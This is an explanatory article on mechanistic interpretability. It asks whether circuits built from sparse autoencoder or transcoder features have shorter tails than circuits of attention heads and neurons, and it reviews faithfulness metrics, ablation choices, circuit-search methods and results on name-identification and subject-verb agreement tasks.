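# Do feature circuits need fewer parts than head and neuron circuits?

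## What a circuit's tail is and how a new basis could shorten it

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's internal parts, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject, or completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Finding circuits is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. A circuit's parts may be big ones such as attention heads, small ones such as neurons, or *features*, which are units that a second network learns from the activity of the first.

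In circuits of heads and neurons, a few parts tend to account for much of the behaviour, while many others each contribute a little. These small contributors are the circuit's *tail*. If a common theory of how networks store information is right, using features instead should shorten the tail. But features are an approximation, so a feature circuit may be small either because features are better units or because the missing parts are now in an error term. Telling these cases apart requires some technical tools.

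### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation using a *residual stream*, which holds one vector per token position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the vector at each position is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added there.

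The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs add. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on one position at a time. In its simplest form, an MLP layer multiplies its input u by a matrix, puts each number of the result through a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by a second matrix, the down projection, to return to the width of the stream:

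h = σ(W_up u), MLP(u) = W_down h

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Circuit analysis depends on removing one term from the stream while leaving the others in place, which is possible because the stream is a sum.

Papers use the word "neuron" for two different kinds of numbers in the formula for the MLP layer. The numbers in h are the *MLP neurons*, and one layer typically has about four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. The numbers in W_down h are *output coordinates*, the entries of the vector that the layer adds to the stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves "neuron" for a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the architecture itself makes special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each axis separately. MLP neurons fit this definition,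 but the stream's coordinates don't, since one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for any direction along a coordinate axis, whether or not a nonlinearity precedes it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes MLP neurons from output coordinates and tests both. The "neuron circuits" in two papers may therefore contain different objects, and a comparison with features can come out differently depending on which object is the baseline.

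### Scoring a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph, with the terms of its computation as nodes and the interactions between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. A *node* is one part counted in the circuit: a head, a neuron, a feature or an error term. Researchers usually count parts separately at each token position, so the same neuron at two positions makes two nodes.

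To find out what a circuit can do by itself, researchers switch off the rest of the model. The crude way is zero ablation, which sets every other node to 0. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. They suggest that later parts of the model may rely on a node's average value as a kind of constant, and 0 is far from that average. *Mean ablation* instead replaces the node's value with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that stays the same, so the choice of set determines what is removed. In the Mary-and-John task, the model must notice that one name occurs twice. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would have kept that information. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

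A circuit's score can depend heavily on the ablation method, as Niels and Iván show with a toy case in a LessWrong post on circuit metrics. Suppose part of a model outputs the same nonzero value on every input in the task. A circuit that leaves this part out will probably score very badly under zero ablation. The same circuit scores very well under resample ablation, which swaps in the part's value from another random input, because that value is identical.

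Now let m be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", averaged over many prompts. Write m(M) for its value in the full model, m(∅) for its value with every node mean-ablated, and m(C) for its value with every node outside the circuit C mean-ablated. Then

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Marks et al. and Arora et al. both use this formula. If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.4 and the circuit 3.1, faithfulness is (3.1 − 0.4)/(4.0 − 0.4), or 0.75. The ideal value is 1, but higher values are possible because a circuit may leave out nodes that make the right answer less likely.

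*Complement faithfulness* puts the opposite question. It ablates the circuit, keeps everything else, and applies the same formula:

complement faithfulness(C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The complement's ideal score is 0, since removing the true mechanism should destroy the behaviour. The two scores need not add up to 1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why with logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two identical paths is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit with only one path has perfect faithfulness, but removing it changes nothing, so its complement also scores 1. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both of two parts, so a circuit with only one part scores 0, and so does its complement. Faithfulness alone can make a small circuit look better than it is, because half the mechanism may be missing without lowering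 the score.

Many papers call complement faithfulness "completeness", but Wang and colleagues introduced that term for a stricter test, in which one removes any chosen set of the circuit's nodes from both the circuit and the model and checks that the two still perform alike. Nobody can try every set, and Chen and colleagues follow other recent work in measuring how much performance remains after removing the whole circuit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses "completeness" for a different quantity, the share of the inputs in a graph of one prompt's computation that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. The ideal for that score is 1, whereas complement faithfulness should be low.

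### The curve and its tail

Seeing a circuit's tail requires measuring faithfulness at several circuit sizes. The usual procedure ranks all nodes by their estimated individual effect on m, keeps the top k, measures faithfulness, and repeats with larger k. The estimates are gradient-based because ablating nodes one at a time would take too long. Faithfulness typically rises steeply with k and then flattens. The tail is the set of nodes with small individual effects that must still be added along the flat part of the curve for faithfulness to reach its maximum.

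In an invented example, 10,000 nodes have effects that add up, and the effect of the node at rank i is proportional to 1/i. The top ten nodes recover about 30% of the behaviour, the top hundred 53% and the top thousand 76%. Each tenfold increase in the number of nodes adds about 23 percentage points. Someone who reads only the top ten nodes will have a neat explanation that leaves out most of the behaviour.

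There is no standard cut-off for where a tail begins, so anyone comparing two circuits has to state the faithfulness at which they compare them. The curve also depends on how the nodes are ranked. If the estimates behind the ranking are poor, strong nodes are added after weak ones, and the measured tail is longer than it would be with an ideal ranking. The node count at a given faithfulness is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that reaches it.

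### Why neurons might spread an effect out

Features are attractive because of the theory of *superposition*. The theory assumes that a network represents properties of its input as directions in its vector spaces, and claims that the network can represent more properties than a space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one property slightly shifts the readings for others. If each property is rarely present, this interference does little harm, and a nonlinear function can filter much of it out.

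Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks in 2022. They trained a model to compress five properties of differing importance into two dimensions. When all the properties were frequently present, the model kept only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the model kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

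When properties are arranged in a pentagon, hardly any of them can lie along an axis. Similarly, in thousands of dimensions, a concept's direction will generally have a small component on each of many neurons, and each neuron will take part in many concepts. Ameisen and colleagues write that models must "smear" concepts across neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argue in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that interpretable features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons, so a circuit that tracks them neuron by neuron becomes intractably large. On this view, much of the tail is an artefact of the chosen units, which split a single computation into many small parts.

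Superposition may not be the cause of any particular tail. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated things without it. If a model has no more features than dimensions, and the features are at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes, the neurons respond to mixtures of features even though the features aren't crowded. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. A better-aligned basis would help shorten the tail in both cases, but if rotation is the only cause, that basis would need no more units than there are neurons.

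A new basis might also fail to shorten the tail for two more important reasons. First, a privileged basis makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, and where they do, changing the basis won't help. Second, the behaviour may really rest on many small contributions. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers using several overlapping heuristics, which no change of basis could combine into one.

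### What a better basis can and cannot recover

Suppose a behaviour depends on one MLP layer, and the effect is spread evenly over 100 of its neurons. Each neuron contributes 1%, so recovering half the effect takes 50 neurons and recovering all of it takes 100. Now suppose someone learns a feature whose direction exactly matches the pattern those 100 neurons make together. That one feature recovers the whole effect, so the circuit shrinks from 100 nodes to one and loses its 99-node tail.

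Next suppose that the learned dictionary is imperfect and captures only 80% of the effect. The aligned feature alone brings faithfulness to 0.8. Adding every other feature in the dictionary does not raise it further, because the missing 20% is by construction what all of them together leave out. At a faithfulness of 0.8, the feature circuit has 1 node and the neuron circuit has 80. Reaching 0.9 takes 90 neurons, and no set of features from this dictionary can do it.

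The example generalizes. Let x be the vector of activations that the dictionary describes, with mean x̄, and suppose that m responds roughly linearly to changes in x, with gradient g. The total effect of mean ablation is then g·(x − x̄), which is the same in every basis. Choosing neurons, coordinates or features only changes how this total is divided into terms. A good basis puts most of it into a few large terms. If the dictionary does not reconstruct x exactly, the error is an additional term with its own share of the effect.

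### Autoencoders, transcoders and the error they leave

Researchers get features mostly from three kinds of network. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes an activation vector and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Marks and colleagues,

x = x̂ + ε(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

where the vᵢ are the feature directions, the fᵢ say how active each feature is, b is a constant and ε is the error. Training penalises both the size of the error and the total activity of the features, which leaves most fᵢ at exactly zero. The average number of features active per token is known as *L0*. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries 64 times as wide as the vectors they rebuilt.

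An SAE describes the state of the model at one point. It gives no account of how an MLP layer gets from one state to the next, so tracing a feature before the layer to a feature after it still means going through all the neurons in between. A *transcoder* addresses this by imitating the layer itself. Dunefsky and colleagues define it as

z = ReLU(W_enc u + b_enc), TC(u) = W_dec z + b_dec

with u the input to the MLP layer and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The training loss is ‖MLP(u) − TC(u)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so the transcoder must match the layer's output while keeping few features active, and λ sets the balance. The gain for circuit work is a simple rule for connections. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its output vector with the later feature's input vector. That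 dot product depends only on weights, so it holds for every prompt.

A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) extends the idea. Its features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a^ℓ holds the activations of the features that belong to layer ℓ, the CLT approximates the MLP output at that layer as

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

One feature can then replace a chain of near-duplicates that carry the same information up through the layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

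All three leave an error, defined as the true vector minus the reconstruction. Adding the error back to the reconstruction gives exactly the true vector, so researchers can put an *error node* in the graph beside the features to make the parts add up to the original model again. Some call what the features miss the model's *dark matter*. Later sections discuss what it contains.

An error node is an odd unit to count, however, because it holds much more than a feature node does. At one token position, a feature node is a single number multiplying a fixed direction, whereas an error node is a vector as wide as the stream, which is 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The error's direction changes from input to input, and the dictionary provides no way to divide it further. Including an error node in a circuit restores everything the features failed to capture at that point, useful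 or not. Marks and colleagues concede that errors are too high-dimensional and coarse to compare fairly with neurons, and they report results with and without error nodes. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches one ends there.

In the example above, a circuit of one feature and one error node has a faithfulness of 1. Two nodes have replaced a hundred, but the error node may contain the whole of the old tail. Counting each of the error's 768 coordinates separately would be fairer and might well bring the tail back. Marks and colleagues found that errors held 1–15% of the variance of the activations, but a behaviour can depend on the errors more or less than their share of the variance suggests.

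### Three senses of "compress"

The claim that features compress a circuit can mean different things in different papers, and a circuit can shrink in one sense while growing in another.

In the most direct sense, a new basis shortens the tail if it needs fewer nodes than the old one to reach the same faithfulness, such as recovering 90% of the behaviour. The comparison must apply the same rule for error nodes throughout, and its result depends on whether the circuit covers one prompt or many. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives a toy case. An SAE that must represent two properties, A and B, can learn one feature for each, or it can learn three features: A alone, B alone, and both together. On an input with both properties, the three-feature dictionary uses one node where the other uses two. Over a whole set of inputs, it uses three where the other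 still uses two. Features also split this way in practice. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

A different claim concerns *concentration*, the share of total influence that the top k nodes hold. Ameisen and colleagues compute influence from an attribution graph, a map of the linear effects between features, tokens, errors and outputs on a single prompt. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix A, they sum over paths of every length:

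B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The entries of B that lead to the output logits give each node's influence. The calculation doesn't ablate any nodes, and because it uses absolute values, it counts in full contributions that would cancel in the model. A basis can also concentrate more influence in its top nodes while having more nodes in total. For example, ten nodes might hold 60% of the influence in one basis, with a thousand sharing the rest, while in another ten nodes hold 40% and fifty share the rest. The first basis is more compressed if judged by its top ten nodes, but it is far worse for explaining the whole behaviour because it has 1,010 nodes rather than 60.

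The remaining sense is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. Ayonrinde and colleagues bound the cost of describing one activation vector by

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is now the number of bits for each feature's strength and D the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary usually lets fewer features do the job, but it makes each of them more expensive to name. For one published SAE on GPT-2 small, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each strength, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376. At the far extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token input needs just one active feature, whose name alone runs to about 2,000 bits. (The paper prints 13,993 for this case, which is what comes of multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.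 Either figure is worse than 1,405.) The sparsest description is not the shortest.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to activations, but simple arithmetic extends it to circuits. Naming one of 10 million features takes log₂ 10,000,000, or about 23 bits, while naming one of 100,000 neurons takes about 17. A feature circuit therefore has to be about 1.4 times smaller than a neuron circuit to have an equally short description, which means 71 features against 100 neurons. Adding 7 bits to each node for its strength lowers the ratio to about 1.3. This difference matters little if features cut the node count tenfold, but it decides the comparison if the two circuits are nearly the same size. The calculation also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, whose share per explanation is small when spread over a great many explanations and enormous for one. Neurons need no dictionary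 because they are already part of the model.

Description length has a clear advantage over counting nodes because it includes the bits needed to describe error. In GPT-2 small, at 7 bits per number, a single error node takes 5,376 bits, as many as the original activation vector and about as many as 250 active features from that SAE. Errors are smaller than activations and could be rounded more coarsely, so an error node would actually need fewer bits than this, but still many more than one feature.

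## How long the tail is when circuits are built from heads and layers

Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit for the Mary-and-John task by hand in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Their circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit includes 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position. The full model gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, and the circuit comes within 0.46 of that, so it recovers 87% of the difference.

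This count covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer in place, and the model can't do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are knocked out. Even among the heads, performance doesn't rise steadily with the size of the circuit. The 26-head circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a smaller circuit with at least ten fewer heads comes within 0.1 of the full model, partly because it leaves out two heads that push against the right answer. The larger circuit includes those two, as well as eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are knocked out. Knocking out all the name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%. The model also has working parts for this task that the circuit doesn't list, since in a stricter completeness test, removing some sets of heads left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, or 87%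 of the original logit difference.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found a different kind of tail. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier, the head helps predict "ley" after the next "Durs". Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about such a head by feeding it the real text only along the paths that matter under the hypothesis, and a random other text along the rest. The model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Feeding its two induction heads only from other texts raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and a hypothesis's score is the share of this 0.053 increase that its test avoids.

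The textbook account uses only the token embeddings and one earlier head, which copies information from the previous token. It restored 35%. Including the other first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens raised this to 62%. Letting the matching depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%, and a better description of three heads that look for copies of the current token raised it to 86%. The last step, to 89%, required a list of special cases for quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and the full stop. Another version reached 91% by letting four first-layer heads run unaltered, which explains less about what they do. The whole model has only sixteen heads, so this tail is a growing list of qualifications about what a few parts do, rather than a long list of parts.

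Neither experiment gives a curve of faithfulness against size. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured one for the Mary-and-John task after training GPT-2 small on another billion tokens of web text. Elimadi measured circuit size in edges, of which there are 32,491 between the model's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one edge carried its value from a contrasting prompt. The contrasting prompt had the two names swapped, and every edge outside the circuit took its value from that prompt.

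| Faithfulness | Edges needed | Share of all edges | Edges needed after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 3.1% | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 3.1% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 12% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 49% | 2,000 |

Going from 85% to 95% takes sixteen times as many edges and ends with half the graph. These figures are coarse because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, and the size needed to reach each percentage could lie anywhere between two of them. The percentages also mean something different from Wang and colleagues' 87%. With the names swapped, a fully ablated model favors the wrong name about as strongly as the intact model favors the right one, so a score of 50% means roughly that the model favors neither.

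The last column comes from a second copy of the model, which Elimadi trained adversarially on the same text, perturbing its token embeddings in whatever way most raised the loss. Both copies choose the right name more than 99% of the time, but the second needs an eighth as many edges to reach 95%. The length of the tail therefore depends on more than the architecture, the task and the choice of units. Adversarial training may concentrate the computation in fewer edges. It may instead make the gradient estimates more accurate, in which case the ranking of edges improved but the circuit didn't shrink.

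### Ten larger models on ordinary text

All these figures concern narrow skills in small models. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, tried to reproduce a model's whole next-token distribution on ordinary text. They tested ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral, on 5,000 sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The sequences averaged 40 words.

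Their graph is much finer than Elimadi's. A node is the state of the residual stream at one token position, before or after one sublayer. An attention edge is what one head moves from one token to another. Each MLP layer and the residual stream itself also have edges at every position. For an input of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 5,022,103 edges, over 99% of them attention edges.

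Ablating millions of edges one by one is out of the question, so Kervadec and colleagues rank them by size. If edge e carries the vector v_e into a node, its score is

I(e) = ‖v_e‖₁ / Σ ‖v_e′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries and the sum runs over all edges e′ into the same node. The method, called s-Trace, starts at the last token in the last layer and adds the incoming edge with the highest score. The edges into the node at the other end then become available too, and the method again takes the best edge on offer, until it has used up a budget of s edges. The resulting subgraph is a *trace*. To test it, Kervadec and colleagues set every other edge to zero, run the model, and compare the new distribution P̂ with the original P using total variation distance:

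TV = ½ Σ |P(w) − P̂(w)|

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the trace gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.3, even though both rank the same token first. This is a far stricter test than checking which of two names is ranked higher.

Traces with fewer than 0.01% of the edges are useless. Between 0.01% and 1%, the error drops steeply. A trace with about 0.1% of the edges recovers the model's most likely token, and one with about 1% recovers the tokens that make up the top 40–60% of the probability. Progress is slow after that, and going past 60% takes an order of magnitude more edges. Once the trace has recovered the top 10% of the probability, the logarithm of its size grows linearly with the share recovered, so each additional percentage point multiplies the number of edges by the same factor. The invented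 example in the previous section had the same shape, with every tenfold increase in nodes adding the same number of percentage points.

In the graph with 5 million edges, 0.1% is about 5,000 edges and 1% is about 50,000, all for predicting one token. Both are too many to read edge by edge. Much of the 0.1% circuit may also consist of parts the model uses for many inputs, since two random inputs share about half of their components at that size. In Qwen3-14B, a fifth of the components supply 80% of the edges in circuits of that size.

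As a trace grows, a larger share of its edges comes from later layers and from attention heads. At 0.1% of the edges, about 80% of the trace in Qwen3-14B lies in roughly the first half of the layers, and the trace is roughly 50% attention, 30% residual stream and 20% MLP. Kervadec and colleagues interpret the shift as later attention refining a rough early prediction. The change in layers may support that interpretation, but the growing share of attention is weaker evidence because there are few other edges to add. With 100 tokens and 32 layers, there are only about 9,600 MLP and residual edges, or 0.2% of the total, so a trace with 1% of the edges must be at least 80% attention, however the method ranks them.

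The length of the tail also varies with the input. Kervadec and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, which is larger when the error takes longer to fall. This area correlates modestly with the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The correlation ranges from 0.04 to 0.37 depending on the model, with a mean of 0.22. When the model is confident, a very small trace can be nearly perfect, while for uncertain predictions the error keeps falling slowly as the trace grows. This is probably partly built into the measure, because when nearly all the probability is on one token, a trace that reproduces that prediction has little error left. Areas also tend to be larger when the predicted token is rarer, with correlations between frequency and area of −0.22 to −0.45. Inputs with larger areas in one model tend to have larger areas in others (the mean correlation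 between two models is 0.52), so the variation is not just noise in the search.

### How much of the curve comes from the ranking

Kervadec and colleagues call their result an upper bound, since a better ranking could find smaller traces. Vector size is a crude guide to importance because a small vector may affect the output more than a large one. At every trace size, the method beats a random search that favours MLP and residual edges, but it could still be far from optimal.

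The same group had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about four months before the s-Trace study, in a similar experiment on 13 models (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, *Sparse or Dense?*, January 2026). They built the same kind of graph and also measured edges by the L1 norm, but they kept every connected edge above a fixed threshold instead of comparing each edge with the others into its node. The error then fell roughly in a straight line as the trace grew, with no steep early phase. OLMo2-7B, which appears in both studies, needed about 30% of its edges to recover somewhere between none and the top 20% of the probability. They concluded that computation in language models is generally dense.

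With the later method, 1% of the edges recovers more than 30% of the edges did with the earlier one. Part of this difference comes from input length, because the earlier method's inputs, from January, were half as long. Doubling the length of an input roughly quadruples its attention edges, so a core with a fixed number of edges would shrink to about a quarter of its former share. That accounts for a factor of about four in the thirtyfold difference. Since the units were the same both times, the remaining factor of about seven most likely comes from the change in how the method picks edges.

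Direct comparisons of ranking methods support the same conclusion. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores each method by the area between its faithfulness curve and the ideal value of 1, so lower is better. On the Mary-and-John task, across four models, EAP-IG scores 0.01–0.04 and a random ranking 0.69–0.75. Information flow routes, the framework that s-Trace adapts, scores 0.42–0.83 and does worse than random on Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark version ranks edges by similarity between vectors, which Kervadec and colleagues found works less well than size, so these scores don't show how well s-Trace itself would do. Kervadec and colleagues couldn't simply have switched to EAP-IG, because it needs a contrasting prompt for every input. Swapping two names provides one in the Mary-and-John task, but an arbitrary sentence from Wikipedia has no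 obvious counterpart.

A curve can score near zero and still have a long tail. The area gives every 1% of the graph equal weight, so staying five points below full faithfulness over 60% of the sizes adds only 0.03. Elimadi used EAP-IG and still needed half the graph to reach 95%.

Even EAP-IG can rank edges badly. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models on copying a token from earlier in a sequence. In the models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy. ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one at a time and measures the effect of each removal, found circuits of the same size that recovered 79–99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so its top edges may not connect into a working circuit. They also ran ACDC repeatedly and got different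 circuits that did the same job. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most of these circuits were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Much of what a single search returns is therefore unnecessary, and counting it overstates how large the circuit needs to be.

Another approach is to search for a good set of edges directly instead of ranking edges individually. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and train all the weights together, with a penalty that pushes most of them to 0. On a version of the Mary-and-John task with 30 sentence templates, their circuit in GPT-2 small matched one from ACDC while using 2.65 times fewer edges. When each method kept 3.4% of the edges, the divergence from the full model's output was 0.25 for edge pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for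 plain edge attribution patching.

They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which is about as large as the biggest model in the s-Trace study. On evaluating Boolean expressions, a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 edges (0.03%) reached 79.25% accuracy, against 82% for the full model. Each edge covers all token positions at once, so this percentage isn't comparable with those for s-Trace. The circuit also matches the model less closely than the accuracies suggest, because the two gave different answers on 10% of the prompts. Still, the result shows that a large model can have a very small circuit for a narrow task, even when reproducing its full distribution on ordinary text seems to need a great many edges.

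A better search can shorten the measured tail by a factor of two or three, and sometimes by far more, even when the units stay the same. If a feature circuit is smaller than a circuit of heads or neurons, a better ranking of the features has to be ruled out as the reason. A better ranking also changes the result considerably for MLP neurons.

Zero ablation may also lengthen the s-Trace tail. It removes an edge's average value too, so some of the edges added late could be restoring constants that mean ablation would have left in place. Kervadec and colleagues got similar results with a gentler way of removing attention edges, which lets a head's remaining attention weights rise to compensate. They didn't try mean ablation, which is technically difficult in such a fine-grained graph.

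Whatever its true length, this tail consists mostly of attention edges, at least by count. Transcoders replace only the MLP layers, so they can't merge those edges into fewer units. Merging them would require sparse replacements for attention.

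## Subject-verb agreement with sparse autoencoder features

Marks and colleagues reported the first quantitative evidence for feature circuits in a study posted in March 2024, with an extended version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They used SAEs on attention layers as well as MLP layers and the residual stream, so their features could in principle merge the many small contributions of attention too. They ran the same search twice, once with features as the nodes and once with what they called neurons, and compared the sizes of the resulting circuits.

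### Sentences, models and dictionaries

In the subject-verb agreement task, a model reads the start of a sentence and should give a higher probability to the verb form that fits the subject than to the other form. There are four types of sentence, and the sentences come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Type | Sentence and verb | Paired sentence and verb |
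|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents … are | The parent … is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers … like | The athlete that the manager … likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like … does | The athletes that the managers like … do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars … have | The secretary near the cars … has |

In the last two types, another noun stands between the subject and the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would often fail. Arora and colleagues, who later reused the benchmark, report that each type has 300 pairs for finding the circuit and 40 others for testing it.

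The two models are Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and a 2,304-dimensional residual stream. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues trained their own SAEs on about 2 billion tokens. They trained one for the token embeddings and three for each layer (attention output, MLP output and residual stream), each with 32,768 features. For Gemma, they used 16,384-feature SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and chose the one with L0 closest to 100 at each site.

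### From effects to a circuit

The method first rewrites every activation vector as the sum of its SAE's features and the SAE's reconstruction error. This leaves the model's output unchanged but lets researchers alter each feature and each error separately. At a single token position, Pythia-70M has over 600,000 feature nodes and 19 error nodes.

The next step is to estimate how much each node matters. Take "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input, and let m be log P("are") − log P("is"). The *indirect effect* of a node a is the change in m when the model reads the clean input but a takes the value it has on the patch input:

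IE(a) = m(x_clean | a = a_patch) − m(x_clean)

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node. *Attribution patching* approximates all the effects at once with a gradient:

IE(a) ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean), with the gradient taken at a_clean

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many nodes there are. The approximation is good if m is linear in a between the two values, and it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose that a is 0 on the clean input and 3 on the patch input, and that m stays flat until a reaches 1, then rises by 1 for each unit increase in a. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.

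*Integrated gradients* is a fix that takes more computation. It averages the gradient over several points between the two values (ten in this study) before multiplying by the difference. In the example, seven of the ten points lie on the slope, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The extra computation grows with the number of points and with the depth of the model, because nodes that feed into each other need separate calculations.

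Marks and colleagues checked both approximations against exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did much better there, so they used it for the experiments. The choice of approximation can matter a great deal in other models. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found in *RelP* that attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the Mary-and-John task.

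Finally, the method averages each node's estimated effect over the training pairs and keeps every node whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value, so the circuits also include nodes that push towards the wrong verb. Lowering the threshold gives larger circuits. Marks and colleagues scored each circuit on the held-out pairs, using a separate average for each token position in the mean ablation.

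### Fewer nodes for more of the behaviour

Feature circuits of about 100 nodes were enough to explain most of Pythia-70M's behaviour, and about 500 nodes were enough for Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half the behaviour. The feature circuits are about 15 times smaller in Pythia and 100 times smaller in Gemma. If anything, these ratios understate the difference by the paper's own measure, because the feature circuits explain more than half the behaviour.

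In the removal test, ablating only a few features destroyed the models' ability to choose the right verb, while getting the same result with neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. This held even when Marks and colleagues left all the error nodes in place, so removing the features was enough to cause the failure. The test is therefore better evidence that features concentrate the effect than the faithfulness curve is.

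It is weaker evidence about the tail, however, because breaking a mechanism can take far fewer nodes than rebuilding it. The subject's number has to reach the last token before the model can predict the right verb form, so removing a few features that carry it there may be enough to stop the behaviour. Many other nodes may still be needed to detect the number and move it to that position.

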